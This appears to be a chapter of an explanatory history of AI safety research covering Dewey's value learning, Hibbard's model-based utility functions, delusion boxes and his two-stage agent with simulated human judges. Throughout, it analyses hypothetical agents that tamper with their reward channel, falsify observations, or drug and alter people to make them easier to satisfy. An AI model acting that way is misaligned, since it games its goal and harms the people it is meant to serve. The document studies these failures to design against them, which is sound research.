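In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) similarly argued that a reinforcement learner's only goal is reward, whatever its designers hoped the reward would encourage. Designers can set up an environment in which the agent gets its reward only by doing what they want, but a sufficiently capable agent can change the environment so that it gets the reward without producing the intended result. Its earlier good behaviour would have shown only that it had not yet found a better way to get reward.

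Dewey's alternative removes the reward. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and is uncertain which one is right. It weights each by its probability given what has happened, so that the value of an action is

Σ P(future | ha) Σ P(U | future) U(future)

The first sum is over the complete futures that could follow the action, and the second is over the utility functions U in the pool. The agent scores each future under every utility function, takes the average weighted by each function's probability, and then averages over the futures.

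Suppose a gardening robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to its owner wanting the lawn mown and 0.3 to the owner wanting it left for the bees. The utility function for the first preference gives mowing 0.9, allowing for the fuel, and leaving the lawn alone 0.4. The utility function for the second gives mowing 0 and leaving the lawn alone 1. Without asking, the robot's expected score is 0.63 if it mows and 0.58 if it doesn't. If it can ask without lowering its score, and then does what the owner wants, its expected score is 0.93. The robot therefore gains by finding out what its owner wants, and it has no reward signal to tamper with.

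The robot could still interfere with the weights on the utility functions, because they depend on the history, which includes its own actions. If it pressured its owner into saying "leave it for the bees", and its rule for setting the weights counted this answer as good evidence, its score would rise to 1. The rule has to count an answer obtained under pressure as poor evidence, and the formula does not provide such a rule.

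*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) later examined this problem in general. An agent's existing values can affect how readily it learns new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong reported that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, as Dewey's does, although this may be too restrictive for other designs. Dewey's proposal therefore replaces a signal that the agent has an incentive to seize with a learning process that designers must protect differently.

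### Where the tampering happens

Hibbard's happiness machine could tamper with its reward at several points. Cameras and microphones record people, a recogniser judges how happy they are, and the resulting number reaches the part of the machine that learns.

The machine could delude itself by tampering with its observations, for example by feeding old recordings of laughter into its own microphones. The recogniser would work correctly on false evidence, and the machine would no longer be observing the people it was supposed to serve.

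The machine could instead tamper with the reward channel by overwriting the recogniser's output with the highest possible number. Its cameras would still show the world accurately, so it could see that everyone was miserable and yet receive a perfect score, as the chess robot does when it changes its register.

A reward maximiser could also tamper with the people who judge it, by threatening them, drugging them, or replacing them with people who are easier to please. The cameras, recogniser and reward channel would still work correctly, because the expressions they registered would be real expressions from real people. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator, the possibility Hutter raised in 2005.

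The delusion box covers both observations and the reward channel, because in Ring and Orseau's framework the reward arrives as part of the observation. It does not cover the judges, who are part of the inner environment. People have used the word "wireheading" for both self-delusion and the corruption of judges, which blurs the difference.

Yudkowsky's molecular smileys involve no tampering in any of these places. The machine sees the smileys accurately, its reward channel works, and it has not altered any judge. The fault is in the recogniser, which gives a high score to something its designers did not want. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) also lists badly specified reward functions separately from wireheading and delusion boxes. A designer could fix one fault without fixing the other. A perfect recogniser would give fake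 smiles no credit, but a machine that could overwrite the recogniser's output would still have a reason to do so.

The remedy depends on where the tampering occurs. A goal that refers to the world rather than to incoming data could remove the motive for falsifying observations or overwriting the reward. It would not by itself protect the judges, because they are part of the world. Designers also cannot simply forbid the machine to affect people's judgements, since they want it to change the world in ways that make people judge the world more favourably. Curing someone's illness and drugging them into contentment both improve their verdict by changing them. Hibbard treated this as a separate problem and proposed a separate answer in 2012.

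## How does a utility function over a learned model prevent self-delusion?

Hibbard found his answer to the delusion box by thinking about his dogs. He wrote that he could not see them but was confident they were in the kitchen, and that he believed they were resting because he could not hear them. He cared about their happiness and judged that they were reasonably happy. He inferred this from a mental model of his home, built from earlier observations.

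Someone who cares about dogs in this way gains nothing by playing himself a recording of contented dogs. He would know where the sound came from, so it would not change his beliefs about the kitchen, and it might drown out a real whimper. Hibbard's own example was a film on television. The viewer sees and hears things that are not happening, but because he knows the film is make-believe, it changes his model of an imaginary world and not his model of the real one.

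*Model-based Utility Functions* applies this idea to AI. Hibbard posted a draft in 2011, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published the paper in 2012. He proposed that an agent should infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the state of that model. This settles the question his 2008 paper left open. Such an agent scores the condition it infers people to be in, using their faces and voices as evidence.

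Engineers were already defining goals over models they had written themselves. A self-driving car's destination, for example, is a point on a map that its makers supplied. Hibbard extended this method to agents that learn their own models, so their designers have to state the goal before the model exists.

### From history to model to utility

AIXI predicts with every program that fits its history. Hibbard replaced this mixture with a single program, the most probable explanation of the history so far, which he called λ(h) (lambda):

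λ(h) = the program q with the largest P(h | q) ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h. ρ(q) is the probability the agent assigns to q before any observations, which halves with each extra bit of the program's length. The formula therefore favours short programs that fit the history well. The programs can make random choices because Hibbard wanted them to describe a physical world that contains chance.

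Hibbard gives the example of a history with the observations 1, 0, 1 and a program that produces 1 with probability 0.8. The program's fit is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that produces 0 and 1 equally often has a fit of 0.125, so if it is even one bit shorter, the agent prefers it. After 30 observations, 24 of them 1s, the first program fits about 320 times better than the second, so one bit of extra length hardly matters.

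The search for λ(h) can end because a program that lists everything the agent has observed always fits, giving the history a probability of 1. If the list takes 100 bits, its total score is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A longer program cannot beat that score, because it has a lower prior probability and cannot give the history a probability above 1. Hibbard showed that an agent could therefore compute this kind of utility function in finite time, but he admitted that the known learning algorithms need too much computing power for real-world agents.

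Replacing the mixture with one program does not by itself prevent self-delusion. As Hibbard noted, Ring and Orseau's arguments hold for any method of prediction. The protection comes from the second step, in which the agent computes its utility:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here q is the program λ(h), and z is one possible history of its internal states. Each history is a complete account of what may have happened in the modelled world, including what the agent cannot observe. The agent scores each history, multiplies the score by the history's probability given the agent's actions and observations so far, and adds up the results. Suppose an agent looking after some dogs believes with probability 0.9 that they are resting happily, which scores 0.8, and with probability 0.1 that one of them is ill, which scores 0.2. Its utility is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

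The history h contains the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the agent plays itself a recording of happy dogs, h includes the act of playing it. Under a good model, the sound is then explained by the loudspeaker, so the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 and the utility stays at 0.74.

The agent also has to judge all its options with the same model. The 2012 formulas use the letter h both for the history from which the agent learns its model and for the imagined futures it scores. If the agent relearned its model within each imagined future, it might favour a future because the experiences in it would produce a model that rates that future more highly. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard separated the two by having the agent learn the model from its history so far, hₘ, and use that model to score every future history that begins with hₘ. The agent still relearns the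 model as real observations arrive.

### The training period

Because an agent needs a model before it can pursue a goal defined in terms of that model, Hibbard gave it two utility functions. Until time step M, the agent uses a training utility function that makes it explore and learn. It then switches to a mature utility function, which refers to the model. The designer can choose M from experience with similar agents, or the agent can set it by checking how accurate its predictions have become. In many real settings a mature agent would need to keep learning, so Hibbard suggested that it could alternate between the two functions according to the accuracy of its predictions.

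In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard suggested that the training function could be that of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which has no consistent use for the delusion box. This works in a toy world. But he also noted there that knowledge-seeking agents are prone to unintended instrumental actions, and a powerful one could do great harm before step M, because its mature goal would play no part in its decisions until then.

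The designer has to write the mature function before training begins, so it matters how much the designer knows about the environment. In chess, the designer knows everything and can program the goal directly. Hibbard accepted that nobody could define a model-based goal for a completely unknown environment. The physical world lies in between. Designers know that it contains people, businesses and crops, and can describe them. The agent then looks for structures in its learned model that match the descriptions. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching.

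### A world behind two gauges

Hibbard tested the idea on two small imaginary worlds. The first contains three variables, S, R and V, each of which is either true or false. They change at every time step by these rules:

Sₜ = Rₜ₋₁ xor Vₜ₋₁, or the opposite with probability 0.01

Rₜ = Sₜ₋₁

Vₜ = Rₜ₋₁

"Xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent in effect has two gauges, which normally show S and V. Nothing shows R. The agent also has a switch, which is a simple delusion box. While the switch is on, the gauges show whatever values the agent chooses. None of the agent's actions affects S, R or V.

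At each step the agent also makes a guess. It scores 1 if the guess equals R and 0 if it doesn't. The agent has not yet learned that R exists, so the designer cannot name R in the goal and instead refers to the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe.

While the switch is off and no random flip occurs, the gauges usually repeat a seven-step pattern:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
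|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S gauge | true | false | true | true | true | false | false |
| V gauge | false | false | true | false | true | true | true |

The gauges read the same at steps 1 and 4, but both show false at step 2 and true at step 5, so the difference must come from something they do not show. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the pattern usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so the hidden state of the world must have kept advancing while the switch was on. In this way the agent learns to distinguish the world from its own view of it.

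Hibbard wrote a short program to check whether other rules of the same length could produce the pattern. It tried 1,458 candidates, and only the correct rules produced it. The random flips carry a small risk of matching something the agent did by coincidence, which would lead it to learn a false rule. Hibbard argued that the agent would almost certainly learn the right model, but he did not prove that it always would.

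Suppose that the trained agent turns its switch on and leaves it on. It can still work out R from what it last saw, but a flip can now move the world to a different point in the pattern without the agent noticing. By Hibbard's rules, its guesses become less reliable as follows:

| Steps since the agent turned the switch on | Unseen flips that affect the guess | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
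| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.971 |

The first guess is certain because R copies the previous value of S, which the agent saw before it turned the switch on. The next guess depends on an unseen value of S that the agent has to calculate, with a 1 per cent chance that a flip has made the calculation wrong. At the fourth step two possible flips matter. The guess is right if neither happened or if both did, because two flips cancel out, so the chance of a right guess is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. After about 60 steps the chance has fallen to about 0.75, and it keeps falling towards 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

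If the agent leaves the switch off, it can guess correctly at every step, because R always copies the value of S that the agent has just seen. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard put the accuracy of an agent that watches S at 0.99, which is slightly lower than his rules imply.

A single step of blindness lowers the accuracy of the next guess by 0.01. Using the switch brings no gain to offset this small loss, because the score depends on R and false readings do not change R. An agent that gives any weight to the future will therefore leave the switch off. Hibbard proved that the agent will not use the switch if it has learned the correct model and adopted its mature utility function.

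### A variable the agent can see

In Hibbard's second world, the goal concerns a variable that the agent can observe but has to predict, whereas the goal in the first world concerned a variable it could not observe. A single gauge shows this variable, S, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. Two hidden variables count the steps between changes. The agent again has a switch that makes the gauge show any value it chooses. It scores 1 when its guess at one step equals S at the next.

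The agent can discover by experiment that S is distinct from its gauge. It waits for the reading to change, uses the switch to make the gauge show the other value for one or two steps, and then turns the switch off. The gauge returns to its earlier reading, so something other than the gauge must have stored the value.

Hibbard calculated that an agent that watches the gauge can predict S at three steps out of four and has an even chance at the fourth, when the new value is random. Its expected utility is therefore

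¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875

If the agent leaves the switch on permanently, it has an even chance at every step, and its expected utility falls to 0.5. But in Hibbard's framework, an agent chooses its action before it receives the observation for that step. On a strict reading, its information is therefore one step older than his calculation assumes. It can then predict S at only two steps out of four, so watching gives an expected utility of 0.75, which is still much better than leaving the switch on.

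This calculation compares an agent that always observes S with one that never does. Once the agent knows when S changes, it needs to observe S only once after each change, because S then keeps its value until the next. It could choose false readings at the other three of every four steps without gaining or losing anything, so Hibbard's argument leaves it indifferent at those steps.

### Why Ring and Orseau's agents use the box

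Ring and Orseau had argued that most of their agents would use the delusion box. Hibbard explained that his result is consistent with theirs because the utility of their reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents depends only on observations. In Hibbard's second world, the gauge can show that S is true with the switch off, or with the switch on if the agent has set the gauge to show true. The observations are identical in both histories, so a utility function of observations alone must score them equally. A model-based utility function can score them differently because the position of the switch is part of the agent's actions.

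Hibbard stressed that if utility did not depend on actions, the agent could not take its own blindness into account when comparing possible futures. He made the role of actions clearer in the published version of the paper. In the draft, the agent's score in the second world depended on an observation that copied its guess. The published version removes that observation and scores the guess itself.

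A learned model protects an agent from self-delusion only if the agent's goal refers to the world that the model describes. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has a learned model and takes its actions into account, but it still uses the box because it only has to predict its own observations. The agent in Hibbard's second world also earns its score by predicting, but it has to predict S, and the box makes S harder to predict.

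The more confident a reward-seeking agent is that the box works, the more likely it is to use the box. The same confidence makes Hibbard's agent harder to fool, because it then knows to ignore the gauges while the switch is on.

### Does the agent have to keep looking?

Hibbard's general explanation of his results was that an agent needs to sharpen its probabilities about the state of the environment to maximise its utility, and it can do this only if it continues to observe. The explanation fits both examples because both reward a correct guess. If the agent believes with probability P that a variable is true, it makes the more likely guess and expects to score the larger of P and 1 − P. This is 0.5 when it knows nothing and 1 when it is certain, so information raises its expected score directly.

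For most goals that serve people, greater certainty has no value in itself. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility function that gives 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent's expected utility is the probability that Smith is healthy. Suppose this probability is 0.8 and the agent could give him a perfect medical test. The test has a 0.8 chance of raising the probability to 1 and a 0.2 chance of lowering it to 0, so the average afterwards is still 0.8.

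They become valuable when the agent can act on them. Suppose that a treatment cures the illness three times out of four, but makes one healthy person in five ill. If the agent treats Smith without testing him, the probability that he ends up healthy is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.79

which is slightly worse than leaving him alone. If the agent tests him first and treats him only if he is ill, the probability is

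0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95

The test is worth 0.15, and all of that value comes from better treatment. Without a treatment, the agent would have no reason to test him. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard came closer to this explanation, arguing that an agent that observes less predicts less accurately and so chooses worse actions.

Even if the agent has no reason to test Smith, it has no reason to forge the result. Suppose it could make the test return "healthy" whatever his condition. If it knows the forgery works, the result gives it no information about Smith, and the probability stays at 0.8.

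An agent that is unsure whether the forgery works cannot expect it to raise the utility either, provided the forgery changes only the test result and not Smith himself. Suppose the agent gives the forgery an even chance of working. The probability of a "healthy" result is then 0.9, made up of 0.5 for a successful forgery and 0.4 for a failed forgery with a healthy Smith. A "healthy" result raises the probability that Smith is healthy to about 0.89. An "ill" result, which has probability 0.1, lowers it to 0, because it can occur only if the forgery failed and Smith is ill. The average is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0, which is again 0.8.

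This explanation is more general than Hibbard's point about sharpening probabilities, because it applies to health as well as to guesses, and to predictable worlds as well as random ones. Hibbard gave a very similar explanation in his 2011 draft. He wrote that people who deliberately alter their perceptions understand that external reality has not changed, and because their goals refer to that reality, they judge those goals as they did before. He left this out of the published paper, which based its general case on sharper probabilities.

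An agent that gains nothing from false observations might still stop watching people if watching them takes resources it could use elsewhere. If it can act on what it learns, it has a reason to keep its sensors working, and Hibbard suggested that it may also have a reason to improve them. This would be good if a medical agent bought a better scanner, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to put cameras in everyone's home. Better information is useful for so many goals that acquiring it could become an unintended instrumental action.

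### The limits of the argument

Hibbard acknowledged that he had given two examples, not a proof for any broad class of agents. He did prove that agents that change themselves only for a strict improvement would not rewrite their utility functions so that they could delude themselves.

He also pointed out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model doesn't need to observe any further, so its utility function gives it no reason to. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard answered that the universe is fundamentally random and that no agent could ever predict it perfectly. This is only a partial answer, because randomness gives an agent a reason to observe only when it affects the goal and the agent can use the information. Hibbard's second world is random, but most of the time the agent has nothing new to learn from its gauge. Even so, an agent with no reason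 to observe doesn't thereby have a reason to falsify its observations.

A more serious problem is that an agent may model its own sensors wrongly. In Hibbard's two worlds, the agent could turn the switch off and see the true readings return, which showed that the world was separate from the gauges, but real tampering may not be reversible. Suppose an agent has only learned about Smith's health from one monitor. The shortest program that fits its history may treat the monitor's reading and his health as the same thing, since a program that distinguishes them would be longer and fit no better. The agent would then expect a forged reading to make Smith healthy. The preference for short programs, which helped the agent find the right rules in the first world, would favour the wrong ones here.

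The design removes one of the places where Hibbard's earlier machine could have tampered with its reward. The agent calculates its own utility from its model, so there is no separate reward channel. Like Omohundro's chess robot with a goal about games actually won, it would gain nothing by overwriting the stored number. But the mathematical framework does not include the agent's physical parts. Hibbard thought it would be useful for the agent's model to include its own hardware, so that the agent could predict the effects of changing that hardware. He warned that good behaviour could not be guaranteed, because the agent might make mistakes or be unable to stop other agents from corrupting its hardware.

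### Addiction and the hair dryer

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note dated 18 April, Hibbard (2013) compared the delusion box with the lever in Olds and Milner's experiments on rats. He argued that the analogy is precise for a reinforcement learner, whose action increases the reward it observes, as pressing the lever did for the rats. An agent with a model-based utility function has no reward signal, so nothing in it corresponds exactly to the wire in the rat's brain. Hibbard still thought the delusion box was a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to such agents. If one accepts this extension, his 2012 agents avoid wireheading.

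Hibbard also used himself as an example. He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, from his model of the world, that addiction would change his values. He would stop caring about his health and his relations with his wife and other people close to him. Because he cares about these things now, he judges that future to be bad, even if he would no longer mind once he was in it.

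Hibbard argues that an agent should judge possible futures by its present goals, using its present model of the world. He gives this answer both to addictive drugs, which change a person's motives, and to the delusion box, which changes only what an agent observes. The human evidence for this approach is mixed, since many people become addicts despite knowing what addiction does. In his 2011 draft, Hibbard claimed only that most people avoid drugs they understand to be addictive. Human addiction is not strong evidence against his design, though, because human brains respond to reward signals and his agents have none.

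In the note, Hibbard also answered the objection that the agent needs an accurate model, arguing that an agent with an inaccurate one would have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This is true, but that mistake defeats the agent's own goal. An agent that mistakes a forged medical reading for a cure believes it has achieved its goal, so it has little reason to look for the error.

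*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Hibbard with the idea of basing rewards on an agent's beliefs about the state of the world. It also warns that an agent may be able to "game" such a reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. This could happen even with accurate beliefs, since the agent might know that a lifelike dummy is lying in John Smith's bed while its utility function counts the dummy as a healthy Smith.

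## What error did Hibbard admit in 2012, and what replaced the proposal?

In September 2012 Hibbard conceded that, under his happiness proposal, an agent might find it easier to change people than to improve their lives. Defining an agent's goal over a learned model gives it no reason to falsify its observations, but the model also describes people, so an agent meant to satisfy them could still do so by changing them.

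In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) quoted the bargain from his 2008 paper, under which a superior mind must value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. (VisFiles was the *Computer Graphics* column that carried the original proposal.) He wrote that the proposal was in error because the AI will maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and credited Hutter (*Universal Artificial Intelligence*, page 239) and Dewey (*Learning What to Value*) with describing that problem. He said that a new paper superseded the idea in his 2001, 2004 and 2008 publications.

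Hibbard repeated that the claim about tiny smiling faces was mistaken, and called the argument "now moot" because he had admitted the "true error" in his idea. That error would occur even if the machine recognised happiness perfectly, because the people it had altered really would be satisfied.

Hibbard's critics on the SL4 list had come close to this point years earlier, Yudkowsky with his example of a euphoria drug in 2003 and Powell with his example of switched-on pleasure centres in 2006, but Hibbard credited neither. The admission undermines his reply to Powell that the machine would not count permanent stimulation as life satisfaction, because a machine that can alter people's feelings may also be able to alter their idea of a satisfying life. Continual relearning would then make matters worse, because a recogniser rewarded for agreeing with people would come to agree with the people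 the machine had altered.

Hibbard no longer defended the 2001 design, so the smiley-face argument against it is moot. But Yudkowsky's general point was that a machine will seek whatever its learned standard scores highest, even when that score is wrong. This applies to any replacement that also learns its standard.

### Four months earlier

In May, the published version of *Model-based Utility Functions* still cited the 2008 proposal as an earlier example of its approach. This is compatible with the September note, because the paper concerns the form of the goal, which refers to things the agent recognises in a learned model, while the note concerns what the machine was supposed to increase under the 2008 goal.

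Hibbard had expected more from model-based utility, however. In the May paper he offered it as a way to address Dewey's problem as well as self-delusion. He had taken the same view in April in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. There he wrote that utility functions not restricted to rewards from the environment can avoid both problems.

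The two imaginary worlds in the May paper could not have shown otherwise, because the agent's actions do not affect the variables in them. The agent in the first world scores 1 for guessing the hidden variable R correctly. If it could also hold R at "true", it could guess "true" every time and score perfectly without predicting anything. Its model and gauges would be accurate, but it would have changed the world to make its task easy. In the April exchange, Hibbard had noted that people's preferences vary with experience, adding that "propaganda works". He listed this as a difficulty in turning human values into a utility function, but did not mention that a machine might exploit it.

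### An agent that only learns

Hibbard set out the replacement in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). The paper won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, but by 2019 Hibbard thought it was largely forgotten.

Hibbard began from the evidence that people cannot write down their own values accurately. In one experiment, which he later described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which they preferred. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly gave him the other one. Many of the men happily explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Hibbard compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learn from large samples of real language had done better than programs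 built on linguists' rules. He hoped statistical learning would capture human values better than any written list.

This leads to what he called a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning human values accurately requires a powerful AI, but a powerful AI isn't safe until it has those values. In April, Muehlhauser had agreed that a machine able to destroy humanity could learn what people value, if the idea is coherent, but objected that "capability does not imply motivation."

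Hibbard's solution was a two-stage agent, in which one agent learns and another acts. The first stage works as follows:

1. Many surrogate agents, each about as intelligent as a human, talk with people and show them things. Each surrogate deals with one person and has no contact with the others.
2. The learning agent observes the people, their conversations with the surrogates and with one another, and the physical objects around them. It takes no part itself.
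3. After a period that its designers set, it searches for λ(h₀), the program that best explains the history h₀ it has recorded.
4. It reports that program and stops.

A useful model has to predict the results of an agent's actions, so the history must include such actions. Surrogates supply them because the learning agent cannot do so safely, as nobody has yet given it acceptable values. The conversations have another use in the second stage, when the acting agent questions simulated people through the same channel.

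Hibbard argued that the learning agent has no motive to do anything except report the best model. An ordinary agent chooses an action by predicting its consequences and scoring them. The learning agent lacks that part of the mathematics. It gives each candidate program q the score

P(h₀ | q) ρ(q)

and reports the program with the highest score. Hibbard treated this score as the agent's implicit utility function and the report as its only implicit action. The history is complete before the search begins, so no report can change it, and the score depends on nothing but the history and the program. The agent can therefore do no better than report the true winner.

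Suppose program A has a score of 2⁻⁵⁰ and program B a score of 2⁻⁶⁰, and people would give the agent more computers if it reported B. The extra computers do not affect either score, so the agent reports A, which scores higher. The history might contain enough information to work out how people plan to use the report, but the agent does not predict this. Hibbard acknowledged that the result may seem obvious, but thought it worth proving because unintended behaviour is so subtle.

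The proof shows that the agent reports λ(h₀) accurately, but how accurately λ(h₀) describes the world depends on what happened to be in the history. The proof also assumes that the agent consists only of this formula. A practical learner would need shortcuts, and if it planned which data to collect or how to obtain more computing time, it would again be choosing actions for their consequences.

### A search that ends

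Hibbard also had to show that a computer could find λ(h₀). In May, he had written that nobody knew an algorithm for finding the best program, and he had settled for approximations. An unlimited number of other models can fit a history by coincidence, so it seemed a search might never finish.

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* contains the proof that the search ends. No program longer than a plain list of the observations can score better than the list, so the computer has only finitely many programs to check.

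In the same paper Hibbard changed the prior probability of a program n bits long from 2⁻ⁿ, which he had used in May, to 4⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If each had a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the probabilities for each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. With 4⁻ⁿ, the probabilities for length n add up to 2⁻ⁿ, and the total over all lengths is 1.

The proof does not show that the search would be fast. If the list takes 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs to check. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 80 trillion years. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, described the whole design as finitely computable but not practically computable.

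### Simulated people as judges

The second agent acts in the world. It starts with the model that the first agent reported, which includes a simulation of every person on a list its designers have drawn up. To evaluate a possible future, it runs the model forward and asks each simulated person to rate recent experience from 0 to 1. In Hibbard's first version of the formula, a person's rating is

Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

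Here z′ is everything that has happened in the model up to that point in the future, z″ is one way the conversation could then go, and w(z″) is the rating the person gives in that conversation. The formula averages over conversations because the model is probabilistic, and it includes only those in which the person answers within a time limit. Suppose a simulated woman, Anna, answers 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.3, and fails to answer in time with probability 0.1. Her rating is (0.48 + 0.15) / 0.9 = 0.7.

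This differs from asking Anna to write down her values, because her simulation judges vast numbers of particular situations she might never have thought about. For young children, Hibbard later proposed asking the simulated parents or guardians. He also pointed out that the model's designers can talk to a simulated person without understanding how the program produces the answers.

The design gives Hibbard a much better reply to the claim that a machine may accurately model what people want and still pursue something else. The agent computes its goal from its model of people, so improving the model can improve the goal as well as the predictions. If the simulations are accurate, the simulated people will rate a galaxy of molecular smileys close to 0, and the agent maximises those ratings.

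### Judging the future by present values

The first version of the formula still contains the error that Hibbard admitted in September, because it uses the ratings of people as they will be in the future. Hibbard recognised that this would give the agent a motive to change people's values to make them easier to satisfy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he illustrated this with a machine that first earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it gets the reward whether it helps him or not.

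Suppose that the agent can either alter Anna's brain or give her an ordinary good life:

| Possible future | Rating by Anna as she would then be | Rating by Anna as she is now |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alters her | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| She has an ordinary good life | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under the first version the agent alters her, because 1.0 is more than 0.7. Hibbard's repair is to use the last column, so that the agent leaves her brain alone. In his notation, he replaced

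u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) with u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′))

where d is the person. The first bracket shows whose standards apply, and the second shows what those standards judge. Both versions judge Anna's life in the future z′. The first uses the standards she would have by then, and the second uses her standards at z₀, the moment when the acting agent starts work. Since the agent cannot be certain what Anna is like even now, it averages over her possible present states, weighted by their probability.

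Present-day Anna cannot report on a future she hasn't experienced, so she needs a way to inspect it. Hibbard proposed running two copies of the model, one stopped at the present and the other at the future. The simulated Anna in the first copy uses a display to look and listen around the second before giving her rating. The idea drew on Hibbard's main field, interactive visualisation. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell later suggested showing people films of possible lives, Hibbard replied that he preferred displays that viewers can explore.

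The repair relies on the same principle as the argument about the learning agent. Both agents are scored against something in the past, which their actions cannot affect. For the learning agent, this is the history it has to explain, and for the acting agent, it is what Anna valued before the agent began.

The repair also distinguishes between good and bad ways of changing people, which a simple ban on influencing them would not. If Anna is depressed, treatment will change how she judges her life. Her present self may still assign a rating of 0.9 to a future in which she has recovered, and the agent then has a reason to help her. It has no reason to drug her into contentment if her present self would be horrified by the result.

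But her present self has to notice what has happened. In Hibbard's design she explores only a short interval at the end of the imagined history. Suppose that the agent could alter everyone in a single step, that people's present selves would rate that step 0, and that the altered people would afterwards seem healthy, free and cheerful. A visitor who saw only one of the later scenes might give it 0.9. If γ is 0.99, the whole future is worth

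0 + 0.9 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 89.1

while an ordinary good life rated 0.7 at every step is worth 70. The agent would alter everyone. Hibbard wanted γ close to 1 so that the long term would count, but this also reduces the importance of one terrible step. Showing the visitor how people had come to be as they were would help, and his framework would allow it, since the model contains the whole history.

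Even a well-informed visitor may judge some changes poorly. In 2019 Hibbard called it "an interesting question" how current humans would value futures in which their values are changed. People might reject an education whose benefits they cannot yet appreciate, or welcome a comfortable dependence on machines that would gradually weaken them. Under the repair, their present judgement decides both cases unless the agent later updates it, as Hibbard thought it should.

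### Who counts, and for how much

The acting agent combines the ratings of everyone on its designers' list. Hibbard fixed the list at the time the agent starts work, so that it has no incentive to create people who are easy to please. Suppose ten people would rate a future 0.5, and the agent could add 90 new people who would rate it 1. If the ratings of everyone alive in that future counted, the average would rise to 0.95. With a fixed list, it stays at 0.5 unless the original ten like having the newcomers.

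With the list, the designers decide at the start who counts as a person, whereas in the 2008 proposal the machine learned this for itself. Anyone the designers leave out, or who is born later and not added, matters to the agent only as far as the people on the list care about them.

Hibbard did not use a plain average. Before adding up the ratings, the agent applies a function f that rises throughout but becomes less steep as ratings increase:

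u₀ = Σ f(rating of person d) / number of people on the list

One such function is f(x) = ln(1 + x). Raising someone from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 0.080 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.051. The agent therefore gains more by helping people whose prospects are poor, as it would have under the 2008 proposal, which gave extra weight to unhappiness.

The amount of protection depends on how sharply the function bends, which Hibbard left open. Suppose a policy lowers one person's rating from 0.5 to 0 and raises the ratings of several others from 0.9 to 1.0. With a plain average, six beneficiaries are enough for the agent to favour the policy. With f(x) = ln(1 + x), it takes eight. With f(x) = ln(1 + 9x), which bends more sharply, it takes 19. As with the 2008 weighting, a large enough majority can still outweigh the victim.

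Adding ratings also assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's. Hibbard knew of no rigorous way to compare ratings between people, but thought limiting everyone's ratings to the range from 0 to 1 was a reasonable substitute. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he compared this to "one person, one vote" and noted that somebody who rates every future the same has no effect on the agent's choice.

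The comparison is accurate only for the maximum influence a person can have. If one person rates two futures 1 and 0, and four others rate them 0.4 and 0.6, a plain average favours the first future, although four of the five people prefer the second. People who give extreme ratings therefore count for more than people who give moderate ones. The function f adds another distortion by giving more weight to people who habitually give low ratings, whether or not they are badly off.

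Hibbard considered having the agent serve only the person with the lowest rating, as Rawls's principle suggests, but rejected this as politically unrealistic and technically awkward. He compared the weighting f to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare, which help the poorest most without excluding everyone else. In 2019 Hibbard called the weighting "a hack", adding that there seemed to be no good theoretical answers.

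### Does the design rule out extinction?

Hibbard claimed that no unintended instrumental action by this agent would cause human extinction. He argued that every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the agent's utility function does too, and that the agent acts only to increase that function. He made the same claim about any action that a large majority of people would abhor.

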